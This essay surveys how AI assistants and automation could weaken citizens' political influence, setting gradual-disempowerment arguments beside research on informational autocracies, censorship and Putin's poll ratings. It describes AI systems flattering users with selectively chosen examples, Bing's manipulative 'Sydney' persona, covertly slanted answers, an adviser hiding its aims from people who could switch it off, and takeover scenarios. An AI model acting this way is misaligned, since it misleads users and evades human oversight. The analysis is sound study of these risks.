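A flattering assistant can make even an open-minded user overconfident. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats such an assistant as one that selects examples to fit the user's guess. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 50% chance that a new reading scheme works and asks for three examples of schools that tried it. Each example from an honest assistant has an 80% chance of being a success if the scheme works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. A flattering assistant always picks a success. After three successes,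 a parent who assumes the assistant is honest should be 89% confident that the scheme works, while one who knows it always picks successes should still be at 50%. The mistaken parent reasons correctly and without bias, but from a wrong assumption about how the assistant chose the examples.

However, flattering language may not change decisions much. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a model framed its advice in ways that favoured what participants were already inclined to do, yet the advice made choices significantly less polarised in 10 of the 30 tasks and more polarised in only one. This shows that an assistant's tone is poor evidence of what its users will do. But the tasks may not resemble the decisions that worry critics of sycophancy, an objection the paper anticipates, and the results don't rule out an effect on political beliefs.

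Policy may encourage this kind of tailoring. According to *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Trump administration guidance tells developers not to build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. The essay recommends that companies let users openly set a political slant instead of inferring one and adjusting answers without telling them.

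Advice that tells each user what they want to hear pushes people in different directions, whereas a ruler wants everyone to believe the same flattering things about him. Such advice therefore weakens the public's influence less directly. People who have heard different pleasing accounts will find it harder to agree that a government is failing, and even harder to organise against it.

### Nobody steers

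Kulveit and colleagues' account needs no manipulator and no especially flattering assistant. They set it out as six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them this way through deliberate acts such as voting, and also because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need less of either, both sources of influence weaken.
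4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so one that stops serving people can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might eventually struggle even to survive.

The economic route is the simplest. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received around 60% of national income for more than a century. Businesses serve consumers because consumers have money, which most of them earn by working. If machines did the work, most consumers would lose that income. People might still be rich in absolute terms through investments or state payments while controlling an ever smaller share of the economy. In a worse case, machines would outbid them for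 land and energy. People could start losing influence before machines can do the work, because expecting AI to take over a skill gives people less reason to learn it and firms less reason to teach it.

Kulveit and colleagues define culture broadly, to include beliefs, values and practices as well as art and media. They describe ideas as competing to spread from person to person. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, as recipes and crafts do, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. But even harmful ideas have needed living people to carry them. A community that adopted a sufficiently destructive ideology would tend to lose out to its neighbours, and the ideology would decline with it. This has limited the damage from such ideologies, though some have still done terrible harm.

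AI could weaken that limit by creating, choosing and passing on ideas itself. Ideas that machines can easily read and reproduce would then also gain an advantage. A small example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now produce similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Something comparable may already affect voting advice. When researchers asked five AI models which party Japanese voters should support, the models overwhelmingly sent left-leaning voters to the Japanese Communist Party. Stanford APARC reports that the researchers traced this to the information the systems could access.

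A separate worry is that AI could test new versions of spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds faster than people can learn to resist them. Societies took decades to learn how to handle the earlier versions. Meanwhile, human culture could seem to be doing well. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools for making and sharing their art than ever but are marginal within the states that surround them.

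The state depends on its citizens to pay taxes, provide security and administer the law. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, according to Kulveit and colleagues, investment in education under autocracy helped bring about democracy within two generations. Police and soldiers can refuse an order, and their commanders can't treat the population their forces come from too badly. Human officials and judges apply the law with some discretion.

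AI could remove each of these ties. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, automated surveillance and weapons could replace police and soldiers, and software could draft and interpret laws that few people understand. Rentier states already show some of the effects. Citizens who pay little tax are less involved in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. But an oil state still needs people to guard its wells and staff its ministries, so AI could make a government less dependent on its citizens than oil has.

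A state that drifted this way might appear to work very well. Crime and petty corruption could fall, and services could improve. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to determine which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. The government would still be able to forecast unrest and stop it early, depriving people of their last resort.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not rescue a failing one, because institutions can harm each other as easily as they can help. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both governments and public attitudes. A rescue can also move the problem elsewhere. If people lose their wages and the state supports them from taxes on AI, they depend on the state, which depends on them less than before. If the state then protects them from harmful AI content, it gains power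 over what they read. Giving voters more control over the state would help only if the culture that shapes their votes was still healthy.

Most of this argument depends on AI replacing human labour. If people keep a large share of important work, states and companies will still need them. Another doubt, raised in *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, is whether present societies are well enough aligned with people's interests to notice a drift and correct it. If they are not, the danger would be worse, but it would also be harder to tell how much of the damage was due to AI.

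### How convenience gives persuasion its audience

Political persuasion usually fails because most people ignore leaflets and advertisements. An assistant that people use for recipes, homework and tax forms already has their attention when a political question comes up, and they have asked for its answer. Ben Dubow made this point in an early article on chatbots for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He thought this attention would help citizens of autocracies, because they would listen if an assistant they trusted told them the truth about the war in Ukraine or the Tiananmen massacre. Presumably they would also listen if the assistant told them something false.

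Flooding could increase the effect. Roberts suggests that as cheap text makes good information harder to find, people may turn from social media to an AI model to sort it out. Whoever controls that model would then benefit from the confusion, even if nobody believed any of the cheap text. Pan is otherwise sceptical about AI persuasion, but she says that if people use a few models both to produce information and to make sense of it, anyone who controls those models has a lot of influence.

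Habit also makes errors harder to catch. Suppose an assistant slants one political answer in 20. A user who checks half its answers will catch a slanted one about once in 40 questions. If years of good service lead the user to check only one answer in ten, that becomes about once in 200. The assistant is no more biased than before, and the user relaxed for a sensible reason, since 19 answers in 20 were fine. In the censorship example in the previous section, careful citizens could protect themselves only if they knew roughly how much they were missing, which people who rarely check have no way to find out.

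Convenience and persuasion can each erode human influence separately, and persuasion can work even on people who don't habitually rely on AI. But combining the two is cheaper for whoever controls the AI than a propaganda campaign, and harder for users to notice.

### Where the comparison with autocracies breaks

Informational autocrats manage what their citizens believe because they still need their work, taxes and acquiescence. A government that got its revenue from automated industry and had an automated police force could let people believe whatever they liked about it. A fall in propaganda could therefore mean either that a country has become freer or that its rulers no longer need its people.

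An autocrat also faces an informed elite, such as economists with their own figures and journalists with their own sources, who can judge his performance from information he doesn't control. If they and everyone else relied on the same few AI assistants for information, there might be no group left with independent knowledge. This hasn't happened, and the staff of AI companies, outside auditors and academic researchers form an informed elite for AI. A company could still keep them quiet with salaries, contracts or access to its models, or prevent outsiders from seeing how a model works. But competing developers have a motive to expose one another, which an autocrat's ministers usually lack.

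Users can leave an assistant much more easily than citizens can remove a ruler. Switching to a rival product takes a few minutes and carries no risk of prison, so K, the cost of revolt in the autocracy model, is tiny. Easy switching should pressure a company to improve an assistant that is noticeably worse than the others. It won't help users who can't tell that their assistant is worse, or who like it because it flatters them, and it achieves little if every assistant has the same slant.

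In the autocracy model, citizens can also judge their ruler by how well similar countries are doing. But if nobody is in control, competition could push every country in the same direction, and citizens might have no better-run neighbour to compare their own country with.

The comparison therefore works best for a controller who manages beliefs, and fairly well for an adviser that has to hide its aims from people who could switch it off. It fits a flattering assistant less well because the assistant isn't hiding a ruler's failures, though its users also have to decide how far to trust a biased source.

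### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios portray the public as surprisingly passive. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. People interpret new technology, organise and fight over it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers did so in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and radicals who have lost their jobs or independence to it.

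Countries also differ. The European Union regulates markets more heavily than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both companies and public debate. Jedlička expects disempowerment to follow several paths at different speeds around the world. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology exists.

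This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance can also fail. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a gradual scenario could run for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Strikes work only while employers need workers, so the outcome depends on whether people object while they still have that leverage. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that by the time most people had lost something worth fighting for, an automated security force might make fighting hopeless.

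The AI researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), agrees that most people could lose their influence but sees no convincing way for everyone to lose it unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning they don't do what their owners want. If machines earn all the income, it goes to the people who own them. Presidents and heads of AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and these leaders are few enough to strike a deal with one another. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group. He guesses that well-aligned AI leaving all humans powerless is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

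Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that formal power often stops being real power. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the monarch, who once had a large say in them and now has almost none. An AI system that serves a government department may be loyal to the department rather than to the minister who nominally runs it. Wealth doesn't guarantee independence either, because culture shapes what wealthy people want. Kulveit gives the example of Elon Musk, whose opinions are influenced by anonymous social media accounts run by people with a tiny fraction of his money.

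Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave up power partly because they knew this. If that is the right precedent, the final step looks more like a takeover than a gradual drift. The commenter acknowledged that persuasion also played a part, because the best writers were commoners and some aristocrats came to agree with them.

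Davidson also tried to build a stronger version of the argument, in which companies stop offering truthful AI on awkward subjects because customers prefer flattery and the truth makes the companies look bad. Eventually even the companies' owners have no adviser who will warn them. Davidson found this more coherent than he had expected but still unlikely, since AI has to be accurate where people can check it, and that accuracy might carry over to subjects where they can't. After this dispute, the mechanism for disempowering most people is fairly well specified and the one for disempowering everybody is much weaker, though the difference may not matter much to an ordinary citizen.

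### Could a peaceful loss of power be harmless?

Groups have lost relative power before without becoming worse off. Industrialisation made aristocrats less important, but many of them lived comfortably through it and nearly everyone else gained. By the same reasoning, people could live on legally protected property and investments alongside more powerful AI systems, as retirees do alongside workers, and could trade with AI systems whose aims differ from theirs. If AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, a world that serves only humans would not obviously be the best one.

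*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that such trade protects people only while AI depends on them. As that dependence ends, the gains from trading with humans fall to zero. People then have enough bargaining power to protect themselves only if an AI's remaining need for them, plus what it would lose in a conflict with them, exceeds the share of resources they require. Economic growth would make that share small, but the AI might still want the land and energy people hold. The paper accepts that laws would protect people if those laws still bound AI after people had lost their leverage.

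Whether retirement is a good analogy depends on who enforces those laws. Retirees are safe partly because they vote, have working relatives and live under a government whose workers expect to retire. Kulveit made a related point to Davidson, that people living off property or redistributed taxes would rely more on the state. Davidson answered that property and wages already depend completely on the state. That is true, but today's state also depends on the people whose property it protects.

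Handing over decisions can also be wise. Davidson argues that if AI systems reliably served human interests and made better decisions than people, refusing to use them could be a grave mistake. Someone could reasonably give up some of their say in how the world is run for a more comfortable life, though the choice is much safer if they can reverse it.

### Do assistants make people harder to control?

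AI assistants may do more to free people than to manage them. Cameron Berg, who runs an AI research nonprofit, argued in a newspaper essay excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Digital freedom* (2026) that censorship in China worked by controlling chokepoints such as websites, search results and social media. Chatbot conversations are private and can turn to any subject, and even China's own heavily censored models have proved hard to keep to the party line. Lukianoff and Thierer, who write on free speech and technology, add that better AI encourages people to test claims and notice contradictions. Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials fear chatbots could lead people to question the party.

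Roberts and Pan remember similar hopes for social media, which helped people organise but also helped governments repress them. A private conversation with an AI assistant still runs through a company's servers, and Pan says Chinese companies have followed the rules on what their models may discuss. DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, once deleted Pan's whole conversation about visiting the Great Wall because Mao Zedong had come up. Chinese censorship may also influence foreign models. Researchers found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*).

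Pan finds it more hopeful that many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and some expertise can alter a model to remove political restrictions. Roberts suggests that AI could also do some of the work of the civic organisations that China has suppressed, for example by searching millions of government documents for evidence of corruption that a citizen could take to court. That would give people leverage as well as better information. Even *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how assistants may disempower their users, predicts that assistants will greatly empower people in many cases.

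Citizens may therefore gain influence if they use a model that the government doesn't control, and lose some if they use the approved assistant. Most people will probably use whichever assistant is easiest to get, so a censor can succeed without fully blocking the alternatives.

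## What comparisons of autocracies show

If dictators have moved from terror to managing beliefs, recent ones should kill and jail fewer people than earlier ones did. They should also hide more of the violence they still use, and be less popular with citizens who know more about them. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman tested these predictions against data from many countries.

### Fewer killings and fewer prisoners

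The dataset covers leaders who first took power after 1945 and lasted at least five consecutive years in a non-democracy, defined as a country scoring below 6 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). The researchers used more than 950 sources, including human rights reports, newspapers and truth commission findings, to estimate how many political killings each leader's government committed up to 2015. They counted assassinations, executions, deaths of political prisoners in custody and shootings of unarmed protesters, but not deaths in fighting between armed sides. They then calculated the average number of killings per year in office for each leader and grouped the leaders by the decade in which they took power.

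| Share of leaders with | Earlier group | Took power in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| More than 100 political prisoners in the worst year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

The 2000s group has only 32 leaders, so 28% is nine people and 16% is five. Reclassifying two or three of them would change the percentages noticeably but not close gaps this wide. The fall is steeper when leaders who faced a civil war or major insurgency are excluded, so fewer civil wars don't explain it. Some recent dictators are still extremely violent. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria killed nearly 1,500 people a year by these estimates.

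Estimates of state violence are rough, and Guriev and Treisman trust theirs only to separate countries whose records differ by a factor of about ten. They worry most that human rights groups now catch more abuses, which would make the true decline larger than the measured one. But there is also a bias in the other direction, because their own theory predicts that newer rulers hide more, and a ruler who hides his killings well will look in the data like one who rarely kills. A dozen deaths a year are much easier to hide than a thousand prisoners, so the fall in prisoners is more convincing than the fall in killings.

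### Hidden violence and speeches about the economy

Many older dictators publicized their cruelty. Francisco Franco of Spain had a sentence called *garrote y prensa*, or strangulation with press coverage, and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya boasted that his opponents had died on television. Recent autocrats more often charge opponents with ordinary crimes, such as corruption, disrupting traffic and illegal elk hunting. Nicolae Ceaușescu had already used this approach in communist Romania, where he told his security chief to arrest dissidents as embezzlers. The evidence that autocrats now conceal more of their repression consists largely of such examples and is weaker than the evidence from counts of killings and prisoners.

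Hiding violence makes sense only if visible violence harms the ruler. Guriev and Treisman cite research on 46 crackdowns between 1989 and 2011 that each killed more than 25 people at an unarmed protest. The killings set off wider protest in 30% of cases and defections from the security forces in 17%, so most of the crackdowns had neither effect. Crackdowns backfired more often in richer countries and where opposition media existed, which is also where, under the theory, rulers should prefer manipulation.

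Guriev and Treisman counted words in speeches by 18 leaders to see what rulers want the public to judge them on. Words connected with violence made up 1.41% of the speeches of seven openly violent dictators, including Stalin, Franco and Kim Jong Un, compared with 0.51% for five informational autocrats and 0.65% for six democratic leaders. Words about economic performance made up about 1% of the violent dictators' speeches, 2.3% of the informational autocrats' and 1.9% of the democrats'. The language of Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew was close to that of an International Monetary Fund briefing.

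Guriev and Treisman chose these leaders partly because suitable speeches were available. Most of the violent dictators ruled in an earlier, more ideological period than most of the informational autocrats, so some of the difference between the two groups may be due to when they ruled. Word counts also cannot show whether anyone believed the speeches.

### What educated citizens see

Guriev and Treisman studied belief using the Gallup World Poll, which surveys about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries. They used answers from 2006 to 2017 and treated people who had completed higher education as a rough stand-in for the informed elite. Within the same country and year, highly educated people were more likely than others to approve of the national leadership in well-established democracies and less likely to in autocracies. General unhappiness doesn't explain their lower approval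 in autocracies, because educated people there were more satisfied with their own lives than other citizens were. The pattern also remained after allowing for income.

The poll also asked whether the country's media had a lot of freedom. In countries with a free press, educated people and everyone else gave similar answers. In countries with less press freedom, other citizens were more likely than the educated to say that the media were free, and this gap reached almost 8 percentage points where the press was least free. Such a gap would be expected if censorship works best when people don't notice it, but 8 points is modest for a theory in which only the elite knows the truth.

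The approval gap has other possible explanations. Education can change what people want from a government as well as what they know about it, and educated people may be more willing to criticise their leaders to an interviewer. The gap also appears in flawed democracies, so the gap alone doesn't show that a country is an autocracy. Gallup has hardly any surveys from openly violent dictatorships (one from Cuba, none from North Korea or Syria), so its data can't show whether the gap is wider under rulers who manipulate people than under rulers who terrorise them.

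### How Lee and Montesinos did it

Early in his rule, Lee Kuan Yew held more than 100 political prisoners. Later he won over the shareholders of Singapore's main media companies, and the newspapers' supposedly independent boards did the censoring for him. When a journalist still wrote something unwelcome, Lee sued. Lost profits and legal penalties were more effective than his earlier intimidation at getting editors to censor themselves.

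Lee also advised other rulers. After the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, he told the Chinese premier, Li Peng, that when communist students once occupied schools, he had surrounded the buildings, cut off water and electricity, and warned the parents that dysentery would spread. The students left. Li replied that his government was inexperienced in these matters. In 1998, when Malaysia's Mahathir Mohamad arrested the opposition leader Anwar Ibrahim under a security law, Lee berated him for not using an ordinary criminal charge.

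The evidence from Peru is much more detailed, because Vladimiro Montesinos, Fujimori's intelligence chief, demanded receipts for his bribes and filmed himself paying them. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to work out what each part of Peru's democracy cost to buy. Each month, a majority in Congress cost less than $300,000, the judges roughly $250,000, and television more than $3 million. One channel signed a contract for $500,000 a month that let Montesinos review each day's news before broadcast and banned any mention of politics without his written approval. He said he met the channels' owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news.

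Montesinos paid television owners larger bribes than politicians, partly because the owners were richer. McMillan and Zoido think the owners' bargaining position mattered too. Montesinos needed only some of the opposition's members of Congress, so he could replace anyone who asked too much. But he needed every popular channel, since any one of them could expose him. Television viewers also know that millions of others have seen the same thing, which helps people who want a ruler gone find out that they are not alone.

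Montesinos saw no need to buy off the newspapers that educated Peruvians read. "What do I care about El Comercio?" he said of a respected daily that printed 80,000 copies. Members of the elite could read criticism of the government as long as it didn't reach everybody else. He also left alone Channel N, a small cable station owned by the same company. In September 2000, an opposition congressman obtained a video of Montesinos paying a politician to change sides, and Channel N showed it repeatedly. The channels he had bribed then began to show it too. The government collapsed, and Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan.

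Some of Fujimori's popularity came from real achievements. Under him, inflation fell from 7,540% in 1990 to 10.5% in 1995, and the police captured the leader of the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgent group in a war that killed about 69,000 people. His government also used death squads. Because it paid for news coverage as well, Peruvians were judging him partly on news it had bought, and the records of the bribes can't show how much of his support came from that coverage and how much from his achievements.

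### Why violence fell, and whether fear did

Guriev and Treisman think the spread of education best explains the decline in violence, because it gives more people the skills to organise and makes it harder to repress them all. Education rose as violence fell, but the Cold War also ended, human rights groups became more active, and economies came to depend more on foreign investment and skilled workers, and terror drives both away. Comparing cohorts cannot separate the effects of these changes. Rulers may also have become less violent because they saw that dictators who killed many people fared worse after losing power. Among dictators who left office with no recorded political killings, 36% went into exile, went to prison or died within a year, compared with 86% of those whose governments had killed more than 10,000 people a year.

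Low violence can also mean that people are already afraid. A dictator who kills thousands in his first years may need to kill few afterwards, because everyone remembers. Guriev and Treisman allow for this by averaging over each leader's whole rule, but a leader can also inherit fear from the one before. In Cuba, political killings fell from somewhat under 100 a year under Fidel Castro to single digits under his brother Raúl, who governed people Fidel had already frightened. Raúl's police typically held dissidents for a few days, long enough to intimidate them without attracting much attention. A count of victims doesn't show whether citizens think well of their ruler or have learned to be careful, so the argument depends on what people tell pollsters.

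### Whether approval polls are sincere

Russians who dislike Vladimir Putin have good reason not to say so to a stranger. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, tried to avoid this problem with a list experiment. They read one random group of Russians the names of three politicians and another group the same names plus Putin's, then asked each person how many of the politicians they supported, but not which ones. In January 2015, the average was 1.11 without Putin and 1.92 with him. The difference, 0.81, implies that 81% supported him, close to the 86% who said so when asked directly. The team concluded that his ratings were largely sincere.

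When the researchers repeated the list experiment in 2020 and 2021, it put Putin's support 9 to 23 points below the direct answers (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023, *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*). That gap does not by itself show that up to a fifth of Russians were now lying. The researchers had also tested figures whom Russians have no obvious reason to fear discussing, such as Fidel Castro and the dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

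| | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 79% |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 48% |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% |

(The Putin estimates in the table come from lists of past Russian and Soviet leaders, which gave slightly different results from lists of current politicians.)

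The lists lowered estimated support for Brezhnev as much as for Putin. People seem to undercount when a list gets longer, which survey researchers call artificial deflation. Frye and colleagues are not certain, but they think it more plausible that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested than that Russians were also hiding their views of Castro and Brezhnev. The estimates have margins of error of about nine points either way, so a fair amount of opposition could still have been concealed. Both methods show Putin's support rising 15 points between June 2021 and June 2022, so the increase after the invasion of Ukraine was probably real.

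Those experiments don't establish that later polls are accurate. IStories (2024) reported that the independent pollster Levada still found approval of 85–87% in 2024, after two more years of war and prosecutions. And a list experiment tests only whether people are honest with the interviewer. People who sincerely support Putin because they have never seen a critical report about him would pass the test, and they are exactly the citizens the theory describes.

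### Turkey, Russia and Venezuela

Guriev and Treisman's data on state violence stop in 2015, and several of the regimes they used as examples have since become harsher. In 2019 they noted that Turkey might have returned to open dictatorship after the failed coup of 2016, when Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government detained tens of thousands of people. Turkey still holds elections, and the opposition won Istanbul in 2019 and 2024. In March 2025, the authorities jailed the city's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, Erdoğan's leading rival, on corruption charges that he denies. Lee recommended this kind of charge, but jailing the country's best-known opposition politician was not discreet.

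In an interview in Gultasli's *Trump’s Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, Treisman now names "early Putin" alongside Orbán as an example of a spin dictator. In the early 2000s, Putin could get a satirical puppet show taken off the air by making it known that it offended him. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia made it a crime to spread what the state considers false information about the army, with sentences of up to 15 years. In New Lines Magazine's *Spin Dictators with Daniel Treisman*, Treisman links the turn to open repression to changes in who held power inside the regime.

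Lost popularity may have contributed to the rise in repression, but it only partly fits the timing. Putin's approval was close to its lowest level in years when Russian agents poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020 and police arrested him on his return in January 2021, which suggests a ruler turning to fear because persuasion was failing. But repression increased further in 2022, while his approval rose sharply. Manipulating beliefs and openly spreading fear evidently work together, and a war gives a ruler reasons to do both.

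Venezuela's Hugo Chávez was another of Guriev and Treisman's examples. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, claimed victory in the 2024 presidential election without publishing detailed results, although the opposition had collected tally sheets that showed its candidate far ahead. The police arrested well over a thousand people in the unrest that followed. Few Venezuelans can have thought the government competent by then, but it stayed in power. The United States later arrested Maduro, so we can't tell from Venezuela how long such a government would have lasted without outside force.

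These reversals don't contradict the model, in which repression is always available to a ruler who can pay for it. But they weaken the idea that manipulation has permanently replaced fear. In 2025, Treisman's *Autocrats don't act like Hitler or Stalin anymore* still described a global rise of spin dictatorships. He may be right about the number of such regimes, even though some of the best-known ones have moved away from manipulation.

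### Hungary

On 12 April 2026, Hungarians voted out Viktor Orbán after 16 years. He lost to Péter Magyar, a former ally. Orbán's government had withheld state advertising from critical radio stations until its allies could take them over, and it had paid for a large network of friendly media. According to Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute, Magyar's Tisza party won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Orbán's Fidesz won 38.6% and 52 seats. Végh (2026) points out in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* that Fidesz lost under an electoral system it had designed to keep itself in power. Observers from the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) found that voters had a genuine choice but that the parties did not compete on an equal footing.

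The same propaganda had worked four years earlier. In 2022, more than half of voters believed that an opposition victory would send Hungarian men to the front in Ukraine, the political psychologist Péter Krekó said in Lakmusz's *Experts’ takeaways from the Hungarian election* (2026). In February 2026, only 23% believed that a Tisza victory would drag the country into a foreign war, and 43% of Fidesz's own voters rejected the idea, according to an article in The Elephant. The questions are not identical, but the difference in results is large.

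Hungary's economy had barely grown since 2022, and its inflation had been the highest in the European Union. *The End of Orbán?*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recounts that the European Commission was also withholding about €17 billion. In the formal model, a ruler falls when he can no longer pay for both tolerable living standards and manipulation, and Hungary fits that well. Ágnes Urbán, who runs a media watchdog in Budapest, told Lakmusz that a forecast based on economic data had come fairly close to Fidesz's actual vote, and that experts may have overestimated the effect of propaganda.

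Krekó gives more weight to a scandal. Hungary's president, an Orbán ally, had pardoned a man convicted of trying to cover up child abuse, and the ruling party, which campaigned on morality, lost its credibility. After that, even the government's pre-election payments to voters failed to win them over. The propaganda may then have hurt the government. Urbán thinks it drove people who never believed it, especially the young, into politics. In the model, unconvincing propaganda also hurts an incompetent ruler, by revealing the incompetence, but the model doesn't include citizens who become active because the propaganda annoys them.

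Fidesz also lost control of an important channel. It had spent more on online advertising in 2024 than anyone else in Europe. Before the campaign, Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than meet new transparency rules, so two foreign companies cut off advertising that the government could easily afford. The party's AI-generated images and videos, one of which showed Magyar on a leash, were crude enough for most people to recognise as such, and a majority of voters saw such material and disapproved. Their failure is weak evidence about subtler uses of AI, such as slanted answers from an assistant that people trust.

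Orbán's propaganda may also have misled his own side. Social Europe's *Orbán’s Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* (2026) makes this argument in its title, and Krekó likewise says Fidesz came to think it could decide what voters cared about. Fidesz talked about war while Magyar talked about prices, hospitals and corruption, which people could judge from their own lives.

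Conditions in Hungary made it easier to vote out such a ruler. The country belongs to the EU, the count was efficient, and the opposition had finally united behind one candidate. Other informational autocracies have also ended without a return to terror. Taiwan went from informational autocracy to democracy in the 1990s, and Malaysia edged towards a corrupt form of democracy in the 2000s. Both cases fit the model's prediction about a growing informed elite, but Russia also has an educated public and became more repressive. Treisman told Gultasli that no indicator can reliably distinguish a lasting change from a temporary swing while it is happening.

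An election can remove a ruler only if he accepts the result or can't find anyone to overturn it for him. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article reports that Orbán's government considered extreme measures to avoid defeat, but Magyar's lead was too large, the EU would have reacted harshly, and the security forces were not entirely on the government's side.

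## What experiments on censorship and media access show

Vladimiro Montesinos could leave Peru's critical newspapers alone because most people didn't read them. China's government tolerates a similar gap in its internet censorship. Its Great Firewall blocks Google, YouTube, the BBC and The New York Times, but people can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through a computer abroad. In 2015, such tools ranged from free to $25 a month, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated them. Yet only 5% of urban residents in a survey that year had ever got past the firewall, according to a summary of *Censored*, a book by Molly Roberts, partly because two in five had never used the internet. Those who had stayed behind the firewall mostly cited inconvenience, not knowing how to get past it or having no reason to, rather than fear.

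Either the cost and bother of a VPN put people off, or they didn't much want the blocked content. An experiment can separate these explanations by removing the cost and most of the bother.

### Eighteen months of free access

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment with students at two universities in Beijing, one of them among the best in the country. They recruited 1,807 students in November 2015 without mentioning censorship tools, and set aside 331 who already used one. They randomly assigned the other 1,476 to four groups.

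| Group | Students | Free VPN-type tool for 18 months | Encouragement for 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

For the first two months, the encouragement was newsletters about blocked news sites and how differently they covered sensitive events. For the next two, it was four quizzes. Students earned $2.50 for each right answer, which they could find in a couple of minutes on the front page of The New York Times's Chinese edition. The encouragement-only group got the same material but couldn't open the site. Its members ended up with much the same views as the control group, so the encouragement did not change opinions by itself.

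Free access alone barely changed what students read. Only 55% of the access-only group activated the tool, though setting it up took less than a minute. (When Chen and Yang gave away subscriptions to a Chinese video service in the same way, 86% of the winners activated them within a week.) Students who actively used the tool spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly visited a foreign news site.

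The newsletters didn't change this. Once the paid quizzes began, students in the combined group who had activated the tool read the Times for an average of 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading it after the payments stopped, and they read for longer in weeks when it carried more stories that Chinese outlets had left out. In the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, their reading time was 157% above average.

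A few minutes of foreign news a week had large effects. At the end of the experiment, students in the combined group correctly answered an average of 0.9 more questions out of seven about recent censored events than students without this exposure, but they did no better on events that the Chinese media had covered. They expected China's economy to grow by 5.9% in 2017, compared with 6.8% among the others, and their trust in the central government was 1.6 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher, from a base of 21%, but they were no more likely to report taking part in protests.

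Access to the uncensored internet also didn't make the students right about everything. Their forecasts were too low for the Shanghai stock index and too high for American growth. Chen and Yang caution that students who came to resemble existing VPN users had not necessarily moved closer to the truth.

When the free subscription ran out, Chen and Yang offered to sell everyone the tool for $4.50 a month. In the combined group, 23% bought it, compared with less than 1% in the control group. Including those who intended to buy another tool, 52% of the combined group were likely to keep their access. Nearly 21% of the access-only group were also likely to keep theirs, though that group hardly read any foreign news, so some of this demand was for Google and entertainment.

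### Why students didn't look

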